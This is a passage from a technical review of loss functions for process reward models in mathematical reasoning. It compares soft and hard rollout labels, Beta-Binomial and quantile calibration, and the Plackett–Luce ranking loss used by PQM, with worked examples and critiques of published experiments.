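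But noise in one label matters less than it seems, because a PRM learns from many similar prefixes. Suppose it gives the same score to $n$ prefixes from different problems, whose success probabilities have variance $v$. The best-fitting score is the average label. With $M=nK$ rollouts in total, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(v+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{K}\right)=\frac{vK+\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{M}$$

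For a fixed total number of rollouts, the variance of the score rises with K. If the success probabilities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the numerator of the variance is 0.25 for K = 1 and 0.53 for K = 8. So 8,000 rollouts give a score with less than half the variance when they are spread over 8,000 prefixes instead of 1,000. This comparison ignores the compute needed to generate and train on the extra prefixes, and a PRM trained for many passes over the data could memorise the noisier labels. Still, with soft labels, a developer who can run more rollouts should consider labelling more prefixes before raising K.

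### Cross-entropy as a likelihood of counts

Let $k$ of the K rollouts succeed. If each succeeds independently with probability $r$, the count has a binomial distribution, and its negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log\left[\binom{K}{k}r^k(1-r)^{K-k}\right]=K\,\ell_{\text{CE}}-\log\binom{K}{k}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the PRM, so for fixed K, soft-label cross-entropy equals the binomial negative log-likelihood of the counts, up to a scale factor and a constant. It therefore already accounts for the randomness of the rollouts.

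When K varies, the scale factor matters because the likelihood gives a label from 32 rollouts four times the weight of one from 8. Xu and colleagues' labels vary widely in quality. They sample 64 solutions per problem, merge steps that perform the same calculation into a tree, and label each node with the share of solutions through it that end correctly. The tree has 65.5% as many nodes as there were steps, so a node combines about 1.5 steps on average, and many labels must come from a single solution. But each path through the tree is a training example, so a step that many paths share appears many times. This gives the better estimates roughly the extra weight that the likelihood would give them.

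*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varies K, the number of rollouts per prefix, using adaptive Monte Carlo search. The method starts with six rollouts and continues until the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. It groups the rollouts by length and by the generator's confidence, and measures uncertainty within each group. The final estimate weights each group by its size, so it equals total successes over total rollouts, and the grouping affects only when sampling stops. On average, prefixes with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6 got 20 rollouts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 got about 7.

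Their loss is soft-label cross-entropy with equal weight for every prefix, which is risky when the results determine the number of rollouts. Under a simpler rule of the same kind, sampling stops after six rollouts if they all agree and otherwise continues to 20. A prefix with $q=0.9$ then has a 53% chance of six straight successes, which give it a label of 1. Its label averages 0.937 over all outcomes, so equal weighting trains the PRM towards a score that is too high. Weighting each label by its number of rollouts restores the target of 0.9. This weighting gives the binomial likelihood, which is the better choice for adaptive sampling and adds only one multiplication.

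The gradient is $r-\hat p$, so its size depends on the gap between score and label. Ma, Qi and colleagues also claim that targets near 0.5 regularise training by producing weaker gradients, but whether the gradients are weaker depends on the score. When the PRM scores a step 0.5, a label of 0.5 gives no gradient and a label of 1 gives −0.5. When it scores the step 0.95, a label of 0.5 gives 0.45 and a label of 1 gives only −0.05.

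Late in training, when scores are close to the true probabilities, the remaining gradient is mostly sampling error. With eight rollouts regardless of $q$, the gradient's standard deviation is 0.18 at $q=0.5$ and 0.11 at $q=0.9$, the opposite of the claim. The adaptive allocation evens this out through sampling, not through the loss, since 20 rollouts at $q=0.5$ and 7 at $q=0.9$ both give a standard deviation of 0.11.

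Averaged over four benchmarks, the resulting PRM beat one trained on PRM800K from the same family of 7-billion-parameter models by 0.8 to 3.3 points in best-of-4, depending on the generator. One of the benchmarks is MATH500, and Ma, Qi and colleagues state that their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K. If that is literally true, the MATH500 scores are inflated. They also ran no comparison to separate the effect of adaptive sampling from that of the solutions and labels.

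### Learning how reliable a score is

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* objects that cross-entropy treats an observed share of successes as the true probability. The binomial identity weakens that objection. However, a single score can't express how uncertain the PRM is about $q$. A score of 0.5 may mean either that the PRM is confident that $q$ is 0.5 or that it is highly uncertain about $q$.

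The proposed model, BetaPRM, outputs a Beta distribution over $q$ at each step. The distribution has a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the PRM is sure. With $\alpha=\mu\kappa$, $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$ and $B$ as the Beta function, the probability of $k$ successes is

$$P(k)=\binom{K}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The loss is $-\log P(k)$, the Beta-Binomial likelihood. Under this model the variance of the observed share is

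$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{k}{K}\right)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{K}\cdot\frac{\kappa+K}{\kappa+1}$$

As $\kappa$ grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes the binomial one. So $\kappa$ describes spread beyond ordinary sampling error. This extra spread arises when prefixes that the PRM can't distinguish have different success probabilities.

When K = 16 and $\mu=0.5$, a PRM with very high $\kappa$ predicts a count close to 8, and its loss is 1.6 for 8 successes and 11.1 for 16. With $\kappa=2$, every count from 0 to 16 is equally likely, so the loss is 2.8 for both. Low $\kappa$ also weakens the correction to the score. After 16 successes, the gradient in the logit of $\mu$ has magnitude 1.7 with $\kappa=2$ and 8 with very high $\kappa$.

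The Beta-Binomial likelihood has two drawbacks. It is guaranteed to fit the average success probability only if a Beta distribution correctly describes the spread, whereas cross-entropy fits the average whatever the distribution. It also needs at least two rollouts per prefix, because with K = 1 the probability of success is $\mu$ and the data contain no information about $\kappa$.

BetaPRM adds a second term to the loss, $0.05\,|\mu-k/K|\,\kappa$, averaged over steps. Training treats $\mu$ as a constant in this term, so the term changes only $\kappa$. The term is meant to penalise confident scores that disagree with the counts, but it can only lower $\kappa$, and some disagreement is unavoidable. Even when the score equals a true success probability of 0.5, the average gap with 16 rollouts is 0.10. The learned $\kappa$ therefore reflects some sampling error as well as real uncertainty. The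 term still seems useful, since removing it lowered average best-of-16 accuracy from 36.7% to 35.6% for one base model.

The experiments used VisualPRM400K, a dataset of problems with images that records the number of successes out of 16 for each of 3.2 million steps. The baseline was soft-label cross-entropy on the same data. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy averaged over four benchmarks, and F1 for classifying steps as correct or incorrect on the human-labeled VisualProcessBench.

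| Base model | Best-of-16, cross-entropy | Best-of-16, BetaPRM | Step F1, cross-entropy | Step F1, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 36.5 | 37.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.7 | 37.2 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.3 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 62.9 |

BetaPRM selects solutions better than the baseline but is about equally good at finding errors. The selection gain doesn't come from the loss alone. The baseline picks the solution with the highest average score, while BetaPRM also subtracts a penalty for the share of steps with high uncertainty. The penalty has two settings, chosen from a grid of 15 combinations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* doesn't report results for ranking solutions by BetaPRM's $\mu$ alone, which would show whether the likelihood also improves the scores.

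Better evidence that $\kappa$ itself is informative comes from the same work, which uses it to decide how many solutions to sample. The procedure starts with four solutions and stops if the best one is reliably ahead. Otherwise it resamples from a doubtful point in a competing solution, up to 16 in all. It used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate.

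An ablation applied the same procedure to an ordinary PRM, using $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, which depends only on the score $r$, as the uncertainty. BetaPRM was about 2 points more accurate on average and used fewer tokens in seven of eight comparisons. Some individual gaps are small. The OlympiadBench scores are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests about 150 problems, so a gain of 1.33 points there would be two problems.

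### Calibrating the scores of a finished PRM

A PRM is calibrated if solutions continued from the prefixes it scores 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. Both soft-label losses encourage this for the generator that supplied the rollouts. A different generator has different success probabilities, and the PRM's input doesn't identify which generator will finish the solution.

Park and colleagues tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM with six generators and found that it overestimated the probability of success, especially for weak generators and hard problems. That PRM was trained on filtered labels of step correctness, so part of the overestimate is probably due to the different training target rather than a poor fit.

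Under the minimum or last-step rule, overestimation doesn't harm best-of-N as long as the scores keep their order. It does matter when the score determines how many solutions to sample. To have a chance $C$ of at least one right answer, one needs about

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-q)}$$

samples. For $C=0.99$ and $q=0.5$ that is 7. But if 0.5 is only the average of a varied group, a member with $q=0.2$ has just a 79% chance of a right answer in 7 samples. Park and colleagues therefore want a cautious estimate that lies below most of the plausible values of $q$.

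They replace the PRM's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and train it on rollouts for 500 MATH problems. The loss for quantile level $\beta$ is

$$\beta\max(0,\hat p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-\hat p)$$

The expected loss is smallest when a share $\beta$ of the labels lies below $r$. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. At $\beta=0.5$, it is half the absolute error, so minimizing it fits the median.

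These are quantiles of the label $\hat p$, though, not of $q$. With eight rollouts, the 10% quantile of the labels for a prefix with $q=0.5$ is 0.25, even if the PRM can determine $q$ exactly. For a prefix with $q=0.05$, the median label is 0, because two thirds of such prefixes have no successes. Losses that fit the mean don't have this problem, and the Beta-Binomial likelihood models the sampling error separately.

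The method still reduced calibration error considerably. Park and colleagues report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. For solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.082 on MATH500 and from 0.289 to 0.072 on AIME, a harder competition. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, helped with the weakest generators but generally failed on AIME. The AIME scores should be interpreted with care because the smallest generator solves only 0.4% of those problems per attempt, so always predicting zero for it would score almost perfectly.

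A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reached 86.4% on MATH500 with 64 samples for every problem, and 85.7% with 31% of those samples when the 10% quantile set the number. Using the uncalibrated scores instead resulted in about one sample per problem, and accuracy dropped to 75.7%. On AIME the calibrated method saved at most 9% of the samples. The original PRM still ranked the solutions in all these tests.

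A PRM that predicts each quantile separately can put the 90% quantile below the 80% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with conditional optimal transport, learning a map from PRM scores to success rates as the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a gradient never decreases. The map also gives any quantile without retraining. Averaged over the six generators, the method cut the quantile loss by 37% on MATH500 and 34% on AIME relative to the paper's own quantile regression.

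The quantile regression baseline may have been weak. For the same PRM and generators, the Brier scores that Park and colleagues published for quantile regression are lower than those for optimal transport in all twelve cases. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the scores for the uncalibrated PRM also differ, but they leave it unclear whether optimal transport is better.

### Entropy-regularised targets

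Zhang, Wang and colleagues keep cross-entropy and change the label. Their starting point is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original generator, where a setting $\eta$ controls how weak the penalty is. The value of a prefix in that problem is an exponential average over rollouts from the original generator. For rollouts that score 1 or 0, it becomes

$$\tilde p=\frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1+\hat p\,(e^{\eta}-1)\big)$$

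| Share of successes | $\eta\to0$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ | $\eta=15$ | $\eta\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |

The label thus shifts from soft to hard. With 16 rollouts per step, the best setting was 1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on GSM8K. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report best-of-N gains of about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 to 3 points on MATH over earlier PRMs.

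The gains must come from how a real PRM fits imperfect labels. The new label always rises with $\hat p$ and the experiments used the minimum rule, so a PRM with exact success probabilities would select the same solution at any finite $\eta$. The scores can also no longer be read directly as success probabilities, and because the formula is nonlinear in $\hat p$, the target again depends on the number of rollouts.

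## Choosing between hard and soft labels

Four experiments from 2024 and 2025 compared PRMs trained on hard and soft labels computed from the same samples, and their results disagree. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind found soft labels much better. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, found them slightly better. Zhang and colleagues (the Qwen team) and Xu and colleagues found hard labels as good or better. In all four experiments, a hard label of 1 meant that at least one continuation had reached the right answer.

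| Experiment | Loss for hard labels | Loss for soft labels | Measure | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | Step accuracy | 63.3 | 70.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B Qwen model | squared error | squared error | Best-of-512, MATH500 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered data | cross-entropy | squared error | Best-of-8 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
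| | | | ProcessBench F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | cross-entropy | squared error | Best-of-8 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| | | | ProcessBench F1 | 54.4 | 52.8 |

Soft labels did better in the two experiments that used the same loss for both kinds of label. The two experiments where hard labels did better changed the loss along with the label, so their results can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss.

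### Two cutoffs for the same step

Ideal hard-label and soft-label PRMs rank steps in the same order, but they accept different steps at a threshold of 0.5. With eight rollouts, the hard-label PRM accepts every step with a success probability $q$ above 0.083, while the soft-label PRM requires $q$ above 0.5.

The better cutoff for step accuracy depends on how hard the problems are for the generator. On easy problems, correct steps mostly have a high $q$, and the higher cutoff catches errors that rollouts sometimes repair. On hard problems, many correct steps have a $q$ of 0.2 or 0.3, and the higher cutoff rejects them.

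This matters for the result from Luo and colleagues, which is a step accuracy. Their training comparison is clean because both labels used eight rollouts per step and the same loss. (A pairwise loss, which compares alternative next steps, reached 64.2%.) They tested on what they call a small test set built from MATH problems, but they don't state how they labelled its steps, how many there were, or what threshold they applied.

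If the test labels came from rollouts and a correct step needed at least half of them to succeed, the test favoured the soft-label PRM, whose cutoff is also one half. If any success was enough, the test favoured the hard-label PRM. Elsewhere in the paper, a step counts as correct after any success, so the test may have been biased against soft labels. The test set may also have been too small. If the two PRMs made their mistakes independently, a gap of 6.8 points would need about 380 test steps to reach two standard errors.

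The cutoffs should also have made the hard-label PRM accept more steps on ProcessBench. Yet in the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, the two PRMs performed almost identically on every part of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues may have tuned the threshold on the GSM8K part, as the ProcessBench paper did for some PRMs, which would have removed most of the difference between the cutoffs.

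More seriously, both PRMs reported an error in about 70% of the error-free solutions in the OlympiadBench part, while a PRM trained on PRM800K did so in 13%. One would expect this from models that predict success, because even a correct step on an olympiad problem often leads to a wrong answer.

The 1.1-point gap in best-of-8 may also be due to multiplying the step scores, as both Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did. Suppose one solution has ten steps, each with an estimated success probability of 0.8, and another has three steps at 0.5 each. The products of the soft scores are 0.107 and 0.125, so the weaker solution ranks higher. The corresponding hard-label scores are all close to 1, with products of 0.99997 and 0.988, so the stronger solution ranks higher. The product rule therefore puts soft labels at a disadvantage that the last-step rule would avoid.

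### Why filtering favoured hard labels

The Qwen team repeated the comparison on 3 million training samples, again with eight rollouts per step, and found no significant difference between hard and soft labels. They then kept only the 1.5 million samples that agreed with a language-model judge. Both PRMs improved after filtering, but hard labels did substantially better than soft ones on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The loss alone can't explain why this gap appeared, since each label type had the same loss before and after filtering.

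Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a step is either correct or incorrect, so labeling many correct steps below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to tell them from incorrect ones. The other is that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the success probability.

The second explanation is only partly right, because the hard labels come from the same eight rollouts as the soft labels. At $q=0.5$ the hard label is less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.06 against 0.18 for the soft label. At $q=0.125$ it is much noisier, at 0.47 against 0.12. Filtering probably removes many of these noisy cases, because the judge and the rollouts disagree when an incorrect step has one lucky success.

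The pens and notebooks example shows why the first explanation is stronger. Its first hard label of 0 is at step 5, but a competent judge would place the error at step 4, so the filter would discard the solution. If all eight rollouts from step 4 had failed, the filter would have kept it. The hard labels up to the error would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, the same as a human annotator's, while the soft labels would be 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.

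So filtering turns hard labels into labels of correctness, while soft labels still depend on how difficult the rest of the problem is. If the judge is right, every incorrect step that survives the filter has a soft label of 0, and the best-fitting soft-label score is

$$r^*_{\text{soft}} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{prefix})\times \mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{correct},\ \text{prefix}]$$

With hard labels, the target is the probability that the step is correct. Soft labels multiply that probability by the success rate of rollouts from correct steps. Suppose a step in a difficult problem is 90% likely to be correct, and rollouts from it succeed 30% of the time if it is. Its soft target is 0.27. A step in an easy problem that is 40% likely to be correct, with a 95% success rate if it is, has a soft target of 0.38. No threshold on the soft scores can accept the first step and reject the second.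 The hard targets are 0.9 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly.

Xu and colleagues explain their result similarly: correct steps in complex problems may get low soft labels. This explanation is less convincing for their data, because they kept only problems that the generator solved in more than 75% of attempts. Many of their labels also come from a single sampled solution, which makes the hard and soft labels identical, so only the loss differs. Their gap of 0.3 points in best-of-8 is also too small to mean much.

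### How many successes to require

A hard label could also require more than one success. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on the unfiltered 3 million samples. Performance on best-of-8 and ProcessBench fell as the threshold rose, so they recommend labeling a step correct if it has at least one success.

The binomial distribution shows the trade-off. The second column gives the success probability at which a step is equally likely to get either label.

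| Successes required out of 8 | Cutoff in $q$ | Incorrect step with $q=0.125$ gets label 1 | Correct step with $q=0.25$ gets label 0 | Correct step with $q=0.75$ gets label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 66% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 26% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1% | 89% | 3% |
| 7 | 0.80 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A stricter rule removes false-positive labels, but it soon mislabels most correct steps on hard problems. If the developer discards all steps after a 0, as the Qwen team did in their first experiment, a wrong 0 also removes good labels from the rest of the solution.

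The recommendation is specific to eight rollouts. With 64, a developer would have to require five or six successes to keep the cutoff near 0.08. *Athena* (2025), which describes a PRM for problems with images, notes that hard labels also depend on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that continues the solution. It therefore compares the labels from a weak model and a strong one and looks for agreement. This seems sensible, since a strong model more often reaches the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak model more often fails after a correct one.

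### Calibration without better classification

According to the general theory, hard labels can give worse probabilities but better decisions. Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, study predictors that can use extra information during training but not afterwards. For a PRM, rollouts are this extra information. In their method, a first model uses the extra information to estimate the probability that a label is 1. The developer then either rounds this probability to 0 or 1, or draws a random label that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise.

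Random labels have the right average, so the final predictor is calibrated if the first model is accurate. Rounded labels bias the final predictor. Xia and Wainwright add that rounding may still make its classifications more accurate, and they saw a small improvement in real data.

Rounded labels can lead to better decisions than randomly sampled ones because a classifier only has to put its score on the right side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 25 similar steps each have a 60% chance of being correct. Rounding labels them all 1, so the fitted score is 1, which is badly calibrated but leads to the best decision. If each label is instead sampled with a 60% chance of being 1, the fitted score averages 0.6 but falls below the threshold about 15% of the time.

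Rounding can also lead to the wrong decision. For example, if the predictor can't distinguish 60 steps with a probability of 0.55 from 40 steps with a probability of 0.1, it should reject all 100, because their average probability is 0.37. But rounding labels 60 of them 1, so the predictor accepts them all.

The any-success rule is a more extreme form of rounding because it rounds up even very low success probabilities. Soft labels avoid that bias, but they calibrate the classifier to the probability of success, not correctness.

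*Athena*, like *Math-Shepherd*, uses hard labels because they suit ordinary language-model software. A developer with the same constraint could still train toward the same target as soft-label cross-entropy by drawing a new random label each time a step comes up in training, choosing 1 with probability $\hat p$. The gradients would be noisier than with soft labels.

Soft labels can express doubt about whether a step is correct instead of its chance of success. Xie and colleagues began with hard labels from eight rollouts, which gave a ProcessBench F1 of 30.4. They then used a language model to find successful rollouts that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. This raised F1 to 44.3. Next, wherever the trained PRM's score differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score and trained again. Three rounds of this raised F1 to 57.4.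 Some of that last gain may come from the extra training, since they report no control that repeated the rounds with the labels unchanged.

### Matching the label to the use

Chen and colleagues use two targets instead of choosing one. They trained one output of their model to predict step correctness, using judgments by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and another to predict the chance of success, using eight rollouts per step. They rank solutions by a weighted sum of the two outputs.

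The comparison of hard and soft labels covers only the success output. Soft labels scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher in all eight comparisons, which covered two base models, two test sets and two sample sizes. The eight results are not independent, because they reuse the same trained models across test sets and sample sizes. But an advantage for soft labels is expected when the output is meant to estimate success.

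The success output also helped in beam search. With 100 samples on MATH500, the two-output model reached 46.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, against 42.3% for a PRM trained on correctness alone. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 62.5%, against 60.7%. These results support estimating success when the scores guide a search, though they don't compare hard labels with soft ones. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue, from their own search experiments, that the step most likely to be correct may not be the one most likely to lead to the right answer.

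The choice matters most early in a solution, when much of the work remains and a correct step can still have a low chance of success. Once the solution reaches its final answer, nothing is left to sample, so the hard and soft labels are the same. This fits a test by Chen and colleagues on PRMBench, a benchmark for step-level errors, where a correctness model detected errors better in early steps and a success model did better in later ones.

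Hard labels with cross-entropy, after filtering with a judge, are the best-supported choice for judging correctness. Without the filter, hard labels have no clear advantage, and the developer should at least use some human-labelled steps to set the threshold. Soft labels with cross-entropy are better for estimating the chance of success during search, ideally with rollouts from the generator used in the search.

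## Ranking the steps of one solution

The losses so far are pointwise, meaning each compares a step's score with that step's own label. A ranking loss compares the scores of different steps, so the gradient on one step's score also depends on the scores of other steps. The main ranking loss for the steps of a single solution is that of the Process Q-value Model (PQM), which Li and Li presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. In their tests, PRMs trained with this loss usually chose better solutions than PRMs trained with cross-entropy. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses it as one of three training objectives, along with cross-entropy and squared error.

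### Why Q-values should rise and fall

PQM starts from the success probability, but for an ideal policy and not for the model that supplied the rollouts. A policy here is just a language model that continues the solution. If $p_t$ is the ideal policy's chance of reaching the right answer from the prefix that ends at step $t$, the Q-value is its logit:

$$Q_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

A success probability of 0.5 gives a Q-value of 0. If the eight rollouts in the pens and notebooks example had come from the ideal policy and their success rates were exact, the first four Q-values would be 0.51, 1.10, 1.95 and −1.95. Steps 5 and 6, which had no successes, would have Q-values of minus infinity.

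Li and Li work out what order the Q-values should have under an ideal policy and train the PRM to reproduce it. They do not estimate the Q-values directly because nobody has an ideal policy. They assume that an ideal policy is much more likely to follow a correct prefix with a correct step than with an incorrect one, and that it reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from an incorrect one.

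Take two correct steps, $n$ and a later one $m$. Let $a$ be the chance that the ideal policy, starting again from step $n$, still has a correct prefix when it gets to step $m$. Write $S_+$ for its success probability from a correct prefix at step $m$, and $S_-$ for its success probability from an incorrect one. Then

$$p_n = a\,S_+ + (1-a)\,S_-, \qquad p_m = S_+$$

$$p_m-p_n=(1-a)(S_+-S_-)$$

The result is positive, so the later correct step has the higher Q-value. Intuitively, by that step the solution has got past some places where it could have gone wrong.

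For two incorrect steps, let $b$ be the chance that the policy has repaired the error by step $m$. The same calculation gives $p_n-p_m=b\,(S_+-S_-)$, so the Q-value falls as an incorrect solution continues. If the policy never repairs errors, $b$ is zero and all incorrect steps have the same Q-value.

The gap between correct and incorrect steps comes from comparing the probability of success after each with the probability at the start of the problem. Suppose the ideal policy gets the first step right 95% of the time, and goes on to solve the problem 90% of the time after a correct first step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. Its probability of success before writing anything is 0.86. A correct first step raises this by only 0.04, because the policy was already likely to get it right, while an incorrect one lowers it by 0.76. In logits, the changes are +0.4 and −4.0.

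With $c_1, c_2, \dots$ as the correct steps, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ as the incorrect ones and $Q_0$ as the Q-value of the problem alone, the full order from highest to lowest is

$$\cdots>Q_{c_2}>Q_{c_1}>Q_0\gg Q_{w_1}>Q_{w_2}>\cdots$$

### The Plackett–Luce model

Training on an order requires a formula for how probable that order is, given the scores. The Plackett–Luce model supplies one. Each item gets a weight $e^{z}$, where $z$ is its score. Draw the winner at random, with chances proportional to the weights, then remove it and draw second place from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as repeatedly selecting the next-best item from a shrinking pool. The probability of the order 1, 2, …, N is the product of the draws:

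$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}e^{z_k}}$$

The three correct steps of the running example have logits 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which give weights of 1.65, 2.72 and 4.48. Step 3 comes first with probability 4.48/8.85 = 0.51. Step 2 then comes second with probability 2.72/4.37 = 0.62, so the order 3, 2, 1 has probability 0.32. This is the most likely of the six possible orders, but the loss, $-\log P$, is 1.15. The PRM can reduce it by spreading the scores further apart.

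With two items, the formula becomes $\sigma(z_1-z_2)$, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The odds between two items don't depend on what else is in the pool, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) uses this property to keep pairwise preferences consistent across batches of solutions.

### From the order to the loss

In PQM's ranking the last correct step comes first, followed by the earlier correct steps in reverse, then the start of the problem, and finally the incorrect steps. Li and Li use the letter Q for the PRM's outputs as well as for the true Q-values. The two are worth keeping apart, so $z_t$ below is still the PRM's logit. $C$ is the set of correct steps and $W$ the set of incorrect ones. The practical version of the loss is

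$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{z_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{z_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{z_w+\zeta}}$$

Each term is one draw in the Plackett–Luce model, in which correct step $c_t$ must be chosen over the earlier correct steps, the start of the problem ($c_0$) and every incorrect step. Li and Li fix the score of $c_0$ at zero ($Q_0=0$ in their notation), which anchors the other scores. The margin $\zeta$ raises the logit of each incorrect step before the comparison.

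A theoretical version of the loss also ranks the incorrect steps against one another. Li and Li omit this ranking in practice because many steps labeled incorrect in existing datasets are pseudo-negatives that nobody has checked.

The printed formula for the theoretical version has a mistake. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each incorrect step should be compared with the incorrect steps after it. The formula compares it with those before it, which rewards the PRM for scoring later incorrect steps higher, the reverse of the order in the theorem. In the running example, the logits for steps 4, 5 and 6 are −2, −3 and −3, which fit the theorem reasonably well. The correct terms would add 1.24 to the sum for this solution, while the printed terms add 2.86. Training on the printed terms would push the logit for step 4 down and those for steps 5 and 6 up.

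The practical formula is also undefined when the first step is wrong, because it divides by the number of correct steps, which is then zero. The sum has $|C|+1$ terms, so a developer could divide by that number instead.

Here is the practical loss for the running example, where steps 1 to 3 are correct and steps 4 to 6 are incorrect. The gradients include the division by 3.

| Item | Logit | Loss term, ζ = 0 | Gradient, ζ = 0 | Loss term, ζ = 4 | Gradient, ζ = 4 |
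|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0 | 0.211 | fixed | 2.627 | fixed |
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.010 | 2.239 | −0.243 |
| Step 2 | 1.0 | 0.723 | −0.082 | 1.901 | −0.244 |
| Step 3 | 1.5 | 0.811 | −0.185 | 1.621 | −0.267 |
| Step 4 | −2 | none | 0.065 | none | 0.581 |
| Step 5 | −3 | none | 0.024 | none | 0.214 |
| Step 6 | −3 | none | 0.024 | none | 0.214 |

The loss is 0.768 with no margin and 2.796 with a margin of 4. Without a margin, the largest gradient in the table is on step 3, which the PRM already scores highest. Training lowers the score of step 1 very slightly, although the step is correct and scores only 0.62, because the loss requires step 1 to score below steps 2 and 3. Cross-entropy would never lower the score of a step labeled 1.

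With $\zeta=4$, the loss treats the incorrect steps as if their logits were 2, 1 and 1. This puts step 4 above every correct step, so its gradient becomes nine times as large, and all three correct steps get a similar push upwards. For one correct and one incorrect step alone, the modelled probability that the correct step ranks higher is $\sigma(z_c-z_w-\zeta)$. This probability is 1/2 when the correct step's logit is 4 higher, and the loss keeps widening the gap beyond that, with a gradient that shrinks as the gap grows.

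### What the ablations support

Li and Li varied the margin and the treatment of incorrect steps, training on the 390,000 Math-Shepherd solutions shorter than 512 tokens. The table shows their best-of-N results on MATH500, averaged over three generators and five values of N from 8 to 128.

| Margin ζ | Practical loss | Theoretical loss | Only the first incorrect step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 38.5 |
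| 2 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| 8 | 41.3 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 37.4 | 37.4 | not tested |

Margins from 2 to 8 work about equally well on average, while margins of 0 and 16 score 4 to 5 points lower. The best value depends on the generator. For solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a margin of 2 beat a margin of 8 by 2.9 points, while for those by MuggleMath-13B, a margin of 8 was 1.6 points better. The loss curves flattened after about 200 updates at every margin, so a developer can't use them to choose the margin and needs a validation set.

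PQM's advantage depends on the margin. Without one, the practical loss averaged 36.2, below the 38.0 that cross-entropy reached with slightly more training data, so the plain Plackett–Luce order does not explain the advantage. Li and Li attribute the weak result at $\zeta=16$ to neglect of the order among correct steps, and the gradients fit that explanation. In the running example, a margin of 16 gives all three correct steps the same gradient, −0.333, so the loss does nothing to separate them. But such a large margin also requires an extreme gap between steps that the PRM may not be able to tell apart, which could do harm by itself. Testing a loss that keeps the margin but drops the order among correct steps would settle the question, but Li and Li do not report such a test.

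The theoretical loss does worse than the practical one at every margin up to 8, and about the same at 16. Li and Li take this as evidence that the pseudo-negatives are noisy. They may be, but if Li and Li's code followed the printed formula, the theoretical loss penalised the order the theory predicts, so a worse result would be unsurprising even with perfect labels.

The last column comes from a variant that ignores every step after the first incorrect one. At margins of 4 and 8, its average is almost the same as that of the practical loss, but at $\zeta=4$ this average combines a 3.0-point drop on solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B with a 2.8-point gain on those by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The variant's results for margins of 0 and 2 are identical in all fifteen cells of the published table, so one of those rows is almost certainly a copying error.

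If the row for $\zeta=2$ is the genuine one, there is a simple explanation for why the variant needs a larger margin. The practical loss adds up the weights of all the incorrect steps. Suppose a solution has $k$ of them with equal logits. Their total weight is

$$k\,e^{z_w+\zeta}=e^{z_w+\zeta+\log k}$$

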